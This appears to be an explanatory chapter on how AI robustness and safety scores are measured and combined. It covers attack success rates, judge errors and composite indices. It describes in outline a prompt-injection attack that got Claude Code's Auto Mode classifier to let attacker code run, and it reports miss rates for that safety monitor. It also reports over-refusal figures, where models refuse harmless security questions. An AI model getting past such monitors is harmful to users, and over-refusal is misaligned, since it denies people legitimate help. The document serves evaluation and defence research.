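One remedy is to standardise the attack. If everyone uses AutoAttack with the same settings, a difference between two image classifiers can't come from one tester having worked harder. But a standard attack may suit one model better than another. Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B more vulnerable to the gradient attack, but it lowered the success rates that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured for other attacks. The success rate after ten attempts fell from 98% to 75% for attacks that use a second language model, and from 86% to 83% for attacks that use templates. A laboratory that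 had standardised on either of these two kinds of attack would have reported an improvement and missed the increased vulnerability to the gradient attack.

Adaptive testing deals with this by letting the tester change the attack after studying the defence. It is more demanding, and its results are harder to compare because two testers will adapt differently and one may be better at it. The thirteen defences from 2020 also show that an attack meant to be adaptive can still be weak.

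A third approach is to invite many attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of several AI companies and of government institutes in the US and Britain, describe a large public competition in prompt injection. In the Gray Swan results described earlier, only 26% of the participants ever broke a model, which suggests why numbers help. A company that hired one of them at random would have a 74% chance of choosing someone who never succeeded, but if it hired ten, the chance that none of them had ever succeeded would be only about 5%. (Paid testers would probably do better, because they are less likely to give up early.)

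### Zero successes in 720 attempts

A 2026 product test shows how much can depend on these choices. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer. In its Auto Mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user doesn't have to approve every step.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results of a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from another company, Trajectory Labs. The testers prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in Auto Mode.

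As in the earlier tests that found no failures, zero successes only put a limit on the true rate. The 3/n rule is an approximation. For n independent attempts, the exact limit at 95% confidence is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 720, the limit is 0.42%. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent evidence about other scenarios. If each scenario either always works or never works, the last nine runs of each add nothing, so n is effectively 72 and the limit is 4.1%, about ten times as high.

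The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians describe the similarity between runs of the same scenario with a correlation r, which is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The effective number of attempts is roughly

n = 720 / (1 + 9r)

With r = 0.5, n is 131 and the limit is 2.3%. When every run fails, the results contain no information about r, so a cautious reader should use 4.1%. That figure still assumes the 72 scenarios are independent. If the testers had built them all from ten basic ideas, and each idea either always worked or never did, the limit would be 26%.

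All these limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and used them unchanged on the newer ones. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran without restrictions, and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review switched on, so the zero wasn't the result of a faulty test. It shows that the newer Claude models resist attacks designed for an older one, which is easier than resisting an attacker who has studied the new model.

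The test also provides little evidence about Auto Mode itself, because there were almost no successful attacks for it to block. With Auto Mode off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, or 2 times in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

Other tests gave Auto Mode more to do. Anthropic describes one by the company Apollo Research and another that used commands shown to 1,053 paid testers. The last figure in the table is an earlier Anthropic figure that *Measuring the Permission Gate* quotes.

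| Test | What Auto Mode had to stop | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Prompt injections optimised against an older model | 0% |
| Apollo Research | Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 7% |
| Study with paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's earlier figure | Dangerous actions in real use | 17% |

In the Trajectory Labs test, an attack had to fool the model and then get past Auto Mode, whereas the other three figures measure how much the classifier missed when it was shown something dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, puts the share missed well above 17%. Published failure rates for Auto Mode therefore vary widely, with the lowest at zero.

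The Apollo figure had been 12% before Anthropic improved the classifier. Apollo gave Anthropic some of its successful attacks to learn from and kept others back. On the held-back attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed more than the attacks it was shown. But the held-back attacks came from the same testers, who may have overlooked the same weaknesses in both sets.

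### A working attack in fifteen runs

Less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi, 2026), reported attack success rates of 60% to 80% against one of the three models in that test. The user only had to ask for a summary of a web page for the attacker's program to run on the user's computer. *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that another researcher got past Auto Mode by a completely different route.

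Rehberger tried only three variants, five times each, and called the results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* lists three, three and four successes out of five. With three successes in five runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

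That is a poor estimate of the attack's success rate, but it is enough to show that the attack works. If the true rate were 0.4%, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million. Other attacks had not revealed this weakness in 720 runs.

Cornelißen writes that both figures are correct, and they don't contradict each other. Trajectory Labs measured how often a collection of existing attacks works, while Rehberger measured how often a single attack designed for this product works. A company deciding whether to let Claude Code read untrusted web pages needs to know that an attack of the second kind exists, and it couldn't have learned this from the 0% figure.

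Rehberger's attack may also fall outside the category that Trajectory Labs tested. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, at first treated it as an example. He later accepted a reader's point that the model never follows malicious instructions from the web page, and called it a "confused environment attack" instead. If that is right, the 0% result for prompt injection still stands. But the owner of the computer has the same problem whatever the attack is called, and a narrow category makes a score of zero easier to get.

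Anthropic was more careful in some statements than in others. In its announcement, Anthropic said that Auto Mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommended that people check high-stakes changes themselves. When Rehberger reported the attack, Anthropic replied, in his paraphrase, that Auto Mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". But he also mentions a post in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that layered defences could reduce the success of unseen prompt injections to approximately zero. The test doesn't establish this, because its attacks were new to Anthropic but weren't necessarily a fair sample of everything that attackers will think of later.

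Both figures may be out of date. Crosley reports that Anthropic narrowed what Auto Mode approves in its September 1 release, though Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that the change would have stopped this attack.

### When two success rates can be compared

Comparisons between attack success rates go wrong in similar ways even without a new attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate should be treated like a poll result, as an estimate of a quantity in a larger population. That quantity is the probability that an attacker achieves a goal under a given threat model.

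Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if the quantities behind them are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each test measures its quantity properly (measurement validity). In medicine, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence. Adding patients wouldn't help, because the mistake isn't due to chance.

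They found a mistake of this kind in a well-known study of jailbreaks. The study concluded that a newer method, with a success rate of 89%, was more effective than an older one, with a rate of 31%. But the newer method produced 392 answers to each request and was counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful, while the older method produced only one answer. Over 392 independent attempts, a 1% chance of success on each becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. The difference between the two rates may therefore reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the methods.

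Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could do by putting each of 160 requests from another study to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In the original study, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods succeeded on 88% of requests to this model, and most succeeded on less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but most of the jailbreaks may have been no better than repeating the request.

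The same choice affects the figures for Claude Code's competitor. A rate of 5.83% over 720 attempts means 42 attempts succeeded. If they came from 42 different scenarios, an attacker with ten attempts per scenario could succeed in 58% of the scenarios. If they came from as few scenarios as possible, the figure would be 7%. Anthropic's announcement gives only the rate per attempt, so a reader can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

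Measurement validity can fail because the requests are badly chosen. The 160 requests were supposed to break the rules of major AI providers, but one asked how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and would be fine in two. The original study reported success rates of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy. A model that answers harmless questions will do badly on such a test even if it reliably refuses harmful ones.

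### Mistakes by the judge

The judge, which is usually another language model, makes two kinds of mistake. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the test will report

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 requests, and the judge correctly flags all of them. The judge also wrongly flags 2% of the first model's 900 safe answers, which adds 18 and brings the measured rate to 11.8%. It wrongly flags 10% of the second model's safe answers, which adds 90 and brings the rate to 19%. The second model looks much more vulnerable, although the two are equally safe.

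A judge may treat two models differently because, for example, one has an unusual way of refusing. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a judge based on fixed rules and a language model disagreed about whether Claude Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was safer. The rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while the language model put it at 64% and 36%.

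A judge that is equally accurate for two models can still give them different measured rates when their true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For one model, it correctly flags 90% of the real successes and wrongly flags 30% of the safe answers, so the measured rate is 60%. For the other, it flags 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%.

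False alarms have the largest effect on the most robust models, because nearly all of their answers are safe. If a model's true rate is 0.5% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, the measured rate will be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. Many of the best current models have published rates of only a few percent, so small differences between them mean little unless the judge's error rate is much smaller still. Missed successes lower the measured rate. The judge in FAR.AI's cost tests missed 24% of real successes, which would turn a true rate of 10% into 7.6% if there were no false alarms.

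If the error rates are known, anyone can correct the result by solving the formula for α:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For the second model above, this gives (19% − 10%) / (100% − 10%), which is the correct 10%. Finding t and f is difficult because people have to check a sample of answers from each model, and from each attack as well if the type of attack affects the errors. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 2% to within one percentage point, they have to check about 750 safe answers. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model, and say that studies rarely do so.

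### Judges with different definitions of success

The correction assumes that there is a right answer, which the judge can get wrong. But an attack's success can have more than one reasonable definition. Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) used two in *COPEX*, a benchmark published in October for models that use outside tools such as databases and file systems. They scored the same six attacks on four models under both definitions. A program that looked for specific events in the record of what the model did gave an average success rate of 76.7%. A language model that read the record and decided whether the attacker had achieved the goal gave 83.3%.

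Each method had 120 trials, so the gap is only eight trials and could easily be partly chance. The methods disagreed more on some individual attacks than the averages show. On one attack, the program found a success rate of 60% for all four models and the language model found 100%. Neither method is simply wrong, since they count different things. The program checked only whether the tested model used a particular false tool, while the language model also considered whether the tested model trusted or acted on the tool's output. On another attack, the program gave the higher rate for two of the models.

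Changing the language model that acts as judge can matter more than changing the method. In the main part of the benchmark, Birhan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge most kinds of attack, then GPT-5.5 judge the same records with the same instructions. The two judges agreed on 84.2% of 1,892 verdicts. The table gives the success rates for five of the nine models.

| Model under attack | Judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judged by GPT-5.5 |
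|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 74.1% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77.9% | 63.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 does best with either judge, but its lead over Llama 3.2 is 43 points with one and 15 with the other. GPT-5 Mini is slightly more vulnerable than GPT-4.1 according to one judge and 10 points less vulnerable according to the other. When GPT-5.5 is the judge instead of Claude Haiku, its own rate is 15 points lower, but Llama's is 24 points lower. Bias towards models from the judge's own company therefore can't fully explain the differences.

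Some of the COPEX attacks also succeed whatever the model does. Two of the 25 types worked in every trial against all nine models, which adds 8 points to each model's average attack success rate. At least one of the two redirects the connection between the program and its tools, which the model can't see, so safety training couldn't reduce that attack's share of the score. The 8 points don't affect the ranking, but they make every model look worse than its own decisions justify.

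## Combining several scores into one

A chatbot may resist most requests about chemical weapons, fewer about cyberattacks and hardly any prompt injections. Even with perfect tests and judges, a buyer comparing two chatbots would have several scores for each. An aggregate score turns them into one number. Bunzel declined to combine robustness and lost accuracy in this way because any combination hides information, and there is a more general argument against doing it:

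1. A single number ranks every pair of systems, unless they tie.
2. Different threats often rank two systems in opposite orders.
3. Whoever combines the scores must then decide how much each threat counts, and that is a value judgement.
4. Therefore, a single number expresses somebody's values as well as the robustness of the systems.

The argument doesn't apply to every pair of systems. If one system does better against every threat, its weighted average is higher whatever positive weights anyone chooses. So it matters how often the ranking of two systems changes from one threat to another, and how much the choice of weights depends on values.

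### Mean, minimum and geometric mean

Suppose system A stops 90% of data theft attacks and 50% of fraud attacks, while system B stops 70% and 68%.

| Method | A (90, 50) | B (70, 68) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 69 | A |
| Minimum | 50 | 68 | B |
| Geometric mean | 67.1 | 69.0 | B |

The mean makes sense if both kinds of attack are equally common and do equal damage. Out of 100 attacks of each kind, A stops 140 in total and B stops 138. The minimum makes sense if an attacker knows the weaknesses of both systems and gains as much from fraud as from data theft. This attacker always chooses fraud, and succeeds 50% of the time against A and 32% of the time against B. But the minimum depends only on the lowest score, so a system that scored 50 on both threats would tie with A.

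The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. For a given ordinary mean, it is lower the more the two scores differ, and it is zero if either score is zero. Multiplying all the fraud scores by the same positive constant doesn't change the ranking by geometric mean, but it may change the ranking by ordinary mean.

However, the geometric mean can rank systems differently when calculated from failures instead of successes. A fails against 10% and 50% of attacks, and B fails against 30% and 32%. The geometric means of these failure rates are 22.4% for A and 31.0% for B, so A now looks better. The ordinary mean and the worst score don't have this problem.

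Weights can also reverse the ranking. If data theft has a weight of w and fraud has a weight of 1 − w, A scores 50 + 40w and B scores 68 + 2w. A is ahead when w is more than 18/38, or about 47%. Equal weights, which are as much a choice as any others, therefore favour A, but a weight of 45% on data theft favours B.

The choice of how to combine scores is partly a factual matter. If a bank knows how often each kind of attack occurs and how much each success costs, it can use the product of the two as the weight for that attack, and the weighted score then estimates its expected loss. Two people with different values could agree on that calculation. They may still disagree if the attacks do different kinds of damage, since no measurement can show how many stolen passwords are as bad as one poisoning. The frequencies can also change once attackers learn which system the bank has bought. If they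 all switch to the kind of attack the system resists least, the minimum score becomes the right measure.

### Robustness to several threats at once

Two separate scores don't show how many inputs withstand both threats. Suppose a classifier is robust to blurring attacks on 60 of 100 images and to colour attacks on 60 of the same 100. It fails on 40 images under each attack. If these are the same 40 images, the other 60 withstand both attacks. If they are different images, 80 fail under one attack or the other and only 20 withstand both. In general, with shares a and b,

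a + b − 1 ≤ share robust to both ≤ the smaller of a and b

If a + b is less than 1, the lower limit is zero. If the failures were independent, two scores of 60% would put the share robust to both at 36%. With a third threat, also at 60%, the share robust to all three could be zero. To find the true figure, testers have to try every attack on the same inputs and keep the individual results.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 with two limits on the attacker. One was an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and the other was an L1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes across all pixel values.

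| Training | Average of the two accuracies | Accuracy against the worse attack on each image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity attacks only | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| L1 attacks only | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| The stronger attack on each image | 64.1% | 61.1% |

For the last network, an average of 64.1% could mean that anywhere from 28.2% to 64.1% of images withstand both attacks. The measured figure is 61.1%, near the top of that range, so the two attacks mostly succeed on the same images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation. The average is therefore a good guide to robustness against both attacks for this network, but a poor one for the network with L-infinity training, whose average comes mostly from the one attack it was trained against.

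Defending one network against both threats also lowered accuracy. Separate networks reached 71.0% against L-infinity attacks and 66.2% against L1 attacks. If one network matched both figures, and its failures overlapped as much as possible, its accuracy against the worse attack on each input would be 66.2%, about five points higher than the actual result.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that a trade-off between robustness to L-infinity changes and robustness to L1 changes is unavoidable in an artificial problem. Each input has one strong value that usually indicates the right class, and many weak values that each lean slightly towards it. A classifier that relies on the weak values is vulnerable to a small L-infinity change, which can shift all of them enough to reverse their combined evidence but can't reverse the strong value. A classifier that relies on the strong value is vulnerable to an L1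 change of size 2, which can reverse that value but is too small to have much effect on the total of the weak ones. No classifier can get its average error over the two threats below 50%, which it could match by always giving the same answer. Real images are much more complicated, so the proof doesn't show that they have the same limit.

Even accuracy against the worse attack on each image can overstate robustness, because an attacker may combine the two attacks. Another of their networks got 65.7% of images right when the attacker had to choose between an L-infinity change and a rotation or shift. Its accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine reduced amounts of both.

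Average and worst-case scores can differ greatly when more kinds of attack are included. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. As in Kang and colleagues' scores, 100 means that a network does as well as one trained specifically for the attack. The highest average score over the 180 attacks was 67.76, while the highest worst-case score was 3.30. Every network did worse than random guessing under the attack that hurt it most.

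The three networks with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average score. The choice between the two measures also affects which training methods look useful. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues found that longer training generally raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. Adding a million artificial images to the training data raised the average score and made little difference to the worst-case score.

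The worst-case score is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, but it may depend entirely on one of the 180 attacks, and it would probably be different if the testers had set a lower maximum strength for that attack. The top three networks score only 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, so the ranking separates networks that all fail almost completely.

### Rankings as votes

A benchmark can avoid adding up unlike scores by using only the order in which each test ranks the models. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare such a benchmark to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. This lets them apply social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

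Its best-known result is Arrow's impossibility theorem. Zhang and Hardt adapt it to benchmarks with at least three tests and three models, and show that no method based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- No single test always determines the result.
- If every test ranks P above Q, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of P and Q depends only on how the tests rank P against Q, and not on how they rank other models.
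- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

Popular benchmarks usually break the condition about other models. Many of them rank models by win rate, meaning how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen test. Suppose that nine tests rank three models as follows:

- Four tests rank P first, Q second and R third.
- Three tests rank Q first, R second and P third.
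- Two tests rank R first, P second and Q third.

P beats Q on six tests and R on four, which makes ten wins. Q beats P on three tests and R on seven, which also makes ten, so P and Q tie. A fourth model, S, then joins the benchmark. It loses to Q on all nine tests and to P on six. Q now has 19 wins and P has 16, so Q is ahead, although no result for P or Q has changed. (Zhang and Hardt print a figure equivalent to 17 wins for P, which leads to the same order.)

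They searched 11 real benchmarks of this type for lower-ranked models whose addition would most disturb the order at the top. In more than half of the benchmarks, adding such models could move at least one leading model by half the length of the list of leaders or more. These are the worst cases the search found, so a typical new model would have less effect.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averaged scores, because adding S to a benchmark has no effect on P's average. But a test with larger gaps between models has more influence on the average, which is a different weakness. Suppose someone replaces half of the correct answers on a yes-or-no test with random ones. The models should keep their order on that test, but the gaps between them shrink by half, so the test has half as much influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt found that changes of this kind could rearrange the rankings of averaged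 benchmarks too. In both types of benchmark, the rankings were less stable when the tests disagreed more. A benchmark made of 100 copies of one test would be perfectly stable, but it would measure only one thing.

The assumption that any combination of rankings can occur is also questionable. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, point out that real measurements tend to follow patterns, some of which make a consistent ranking possible. They compared language models on 57 school and professional subjects, treating measures of accuracy, speed and answer length as voters. One model beat another if it ranked higher on more measures.

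Majority voting can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Across all the combinations of models, measures and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 80.84% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

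When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. They tried the procedure on 80 datasets from another collection. It gave a full ranking for 40 of them, a single winner for 21 more and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19. A buyer can use a shortlist even though the systems on it are not ranked. A single number must rank every pair of systems, which is a reason to publish something less complete when the evidence is mixed.

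### The Systemic Risk Index

The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard launched in 2026, shows how often results for different threats conflict in practice. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the index, which covers 18 language models and four risks from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. The researchers took 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and gave each model altered versions of every item. Four kinds of alteration change the wording or framing or ask the model to reconsider, and a fifth places the request in a simulated workplace. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores are safer.

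The dashboard can also combine the models of each company. The table shows three of the nine companies, with their worst-case scores.

| Company | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 67.5 |
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 |

xAI and Z.ai are each ahead on two risks. The mean puts xAI slightly ahead, while the lowest score puts Z.ai ahead by almost seven points. This is the kind of pair that the argument against a single number has in mind. OpenAI and Z.ai also conflict, but only because Z.ai leads by 0.6 points on loss of control. That risk would need about 95% of the total weight, with the rest shared equally, to put Z.ai ahead overall.

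Nine companies make 36 pairs, and in 31 of them no two risks put the companies in opposite orders. The choice of weights therefore does not change the order within those pairs. At this level, rankings based on different threats conflict much less often than the argument implies.

Some of this agreement exists only because each risk score is an average. Anthropic is ahead of Google on all four risks, including weapons, where it scores 85.7 and Google scores 60.9. Each weapons score is the mean of scores on HarmBench and SOSBench, which tests whether answers about weapons are specific enough to be useful. Google is slightly ahead on HarmBench, with 97.2 to Anthropic's 94.4, but far behind on SOSBench, with 24.6 to Anthropic's 77.0. Testers are likely to find more conflicts like this if they divide the threats more finely.

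A combined score loses less information when the scores that go into it already agree. For example, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, a 2026 study of ability tests for AI agents, found that a single underlying factor explained 67.1% of the variation in scores across benchmarks, but only 32.0% across individual tasks. A single number therefore summarizes the benchmark scores better than the task scores.

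The choice of tests is also a hidden weighting. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* reports average safety scores in 2025 of 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. The mean of these two is 60%. Adding another test as easy as misinformation would raise it to 72% without any model becoming safer. In the Systemic Risk Index, loss of control and manipulation each count for a quarter of the total, but loss of control depends on one set of forced-choice questions, while manipulation draws on eleven listed tests.

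### Average and worst-case views of the same models

Dashboard users can switch between average and worst-case scores. The worst-case view takes a model's lowest score on the altered versions of each item, then averages these minimums over all items. For the 18 models, this lowers the scores by 14 to 37 points.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
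| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.5 | 65.9 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-oss-120b swap ranks, but the gap between them is less than a point either way. Comparing Llama and Gemma is more informative, because their averages are almost identical but Llama scores 14 points lower in the worst case. Someone who can try several wordings would probably find it easier to get harmful help from Llama.

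The gap between the average and worst-case scores partly reflects the number of versions of each item, just as an attack success rate rises with the number of attempts. If a model fails at random on 20% of versions, its average score is 80, but its worst-case score is 33 with five versions of each item and 11 with ten. The worst-case score also relies on every version being the same request. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of altered versions preserved the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. If a version has become a different request, the worst-case score may reflect the model's answer to that request instead of the original.

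The average also depends on how the alterations are weighted. Emmerson and colleagues take the mean of two figures, one for the reworded or reframed versions and one for the workplace scenario, so the scenario counts as much as the four other alterations together. On this basis, Llama 4 Maverick scores 60.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 60.3. If all five alterations counted equally, DeepSeek would lead with about 65.5 to Llama's 63.7.

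### Weighting by capability

A jailbroken model that knows little chemistry is less dangerous than one that knows a lot. The dashboard therefore has a slider that lets users include capability. If s is the safety score, c is a capability score and w is the weight chosen with the slider, then

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

This is a weighted geometric mean of safety and lack of capability. At w = 0 only safety counts, and at w = 1 only capability does. Suppose a strong model has s = 85 and c = 60, and a weak model has s = 60 and c = 20.

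| Capability weight | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.25 | 70.4 | 64.5 |
| 0.5 | 58.3 | 69.3 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 80.0 |

The two models switch order at a weight of about one third, though the models themselves stay the same. The weight reflects only the user's decision about how much the danger of a capable model should count.

Oddly, the weak model would still score higher overall even if the strong model refused every harmful request. At w = 0.5, a safety score of 100 would give the strong model an overall score of √(100 × 40), or 63.2, while the weak model has 69.3 despite failing 40% of the safety test. An estimate of expected damage would multiply the chance of a failure by the harm it does, so a model that never failed would have no risk however capable it was. One could reasonably defend the formula by saying that a perfect test result doesn't prove perfect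 safety, and that an undiscovered jailbreak would do more damage in the stronger model. But then the combined score no longer measures only what the tests found.

The capability score is also a composite. Emmerson and colleagues take it from version 4.3 of an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability in the current version. Raschka, who compares language models on his website, notes that each category counts for 25% in version 5.0. General office work therefore counts as much as science, which doesn't suit a measure of how much a model could help with a chemical weapon. If the company switched to harder tests and the strong model's capability score fell from 60 to 40, its combined score at w = 0.5 would rise from 58.3 to 71.4 even though the model hadn't changed.

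Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. The table shows how many gave each statement a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

| Statement, in brief | Agreed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I understand how changing the capability weights affects the ranking | 16 |
| I understand how average and worst-case views can change the interpretation | 14 |
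| The dashboard makes clear that one aggregate score can't show that a company is "safe" | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

This was a small convenience sample, and the answers show only what people believed they understood. Still, half of the participants weren't confident about what the score leaves out, even on a dashboard designed to show this.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

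The scores conflict much more when a composite includes usefulness. The Systemic Risk Index reports results from a test of whether models answer legitimate security questions, but doesn't count them in its grades. Of the nine companies, Mistral has the lowest overall safety score and the best result on this test (98.8), while Anthropic has the highest safety score and the worst result (54.6). In 34 of the 36 pairs of companies, the one with the higher safety score did worse on the test.

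Artificial Analysis designed its Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, so that a model can't come first just by refusing everything. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations, including one that tests whether models still refuse under common attacks. For each type of harm, the index pairs the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. The score is a weighted mean of the two shares, with more weight on refusals because the harms are severe.

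Suppose a combined score gives 70% of the weight to refusing harmful requests and 30% to answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would be useless, but it would score 70. It would lose to a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones, which would score 90, but it would beat one that refused 55% and answered 95%, which would score 67. With a geometric mean, a model that refused everything would score zero, and so would a model that answered everything.

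*FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of requests related to national security and public safety, shows how much the weights matter. The Safety Index includes an adapted version as one of its five evaluations. *FORTRESS* gives each model a risk score for harmful requests and an over-refusal score for harmless ones, both out of 100, and lower is better. The last two columns below are weighted means of the two scores after each is subtracted from 100, so higher is better.

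| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Combined, risk counts 50% | Combined, risk counts 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.1 | 60.9 | 41.4 |

The risk scores and the over-refusal scores rank these four models in exactly opposite orders, so the combined ranking depends on how the two are weighted. But the weights don't need to be very precise, because OpenAI's o1 comes first whenever risk counts for between about 8% and 69% of the total. People with different values could agree that o1 had the best balance of the four, and only someone who cared a lot more about risk than over-refusal would choose Claude.

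Scale AI ranks models on its FORTRESS leaderboard by risk alone and prints the over-refusal score in brackets beside the risk score. This avoids a formula for combining the two and lets readers see both, but the ranking is the same as if risk had all the weight.

Artificial Analysis also limits disagreement by restricting the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse. It omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer to such requests is often a matter of judgement. This makes the score easier to defend as a measure of safety, but narrower than its name suggests. A company mainly concerned about biased hiring decisions would learn little from it.

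### The case for composites

The best defence of composite scores is that people have to choose between systems anyway. A hospital that needs one chatbot must choose between the one that best resists cyberattacks and the one that best answers medical questions. Even without calculating a combined score, its staff decide which differences matter most when they pick a product. If they do this by impression, nobody else can check whether they gave any weight to cyberattacks. Using a formula with published weights at least lets others see where they might disagree.

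This is a good answer to the complaint that weights involve values, since the purchase would involve the same values without them. It is a weaker answer when one organisation sets the weights for everyone else, because a hospital and a software company have different things to lose and a fixed formula can't suit both. *Research Output*, a page by the group behind the Systemic Risk Index, describes another rating from EuroSafeAI that gives its dimensions equal weight in one overall grade. The newer dashboard's slider lets users change at least the weight of capability, although they have to understand what they are changing.

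A widely used composite score can also change what developers work on. Zhang and Hardt note that an average rewards progress on an easy test more than on a hard one, because points on the easy test take less effort to gain. With the same limited budget, a developer might gain ten points on an unimportant threat or two on a serious one. Publishing the separate results, as Gray Swan does for each hazard, makes it easier to notice when a developer has chosen the easier gains, but doesn't remove the incentive to do so.

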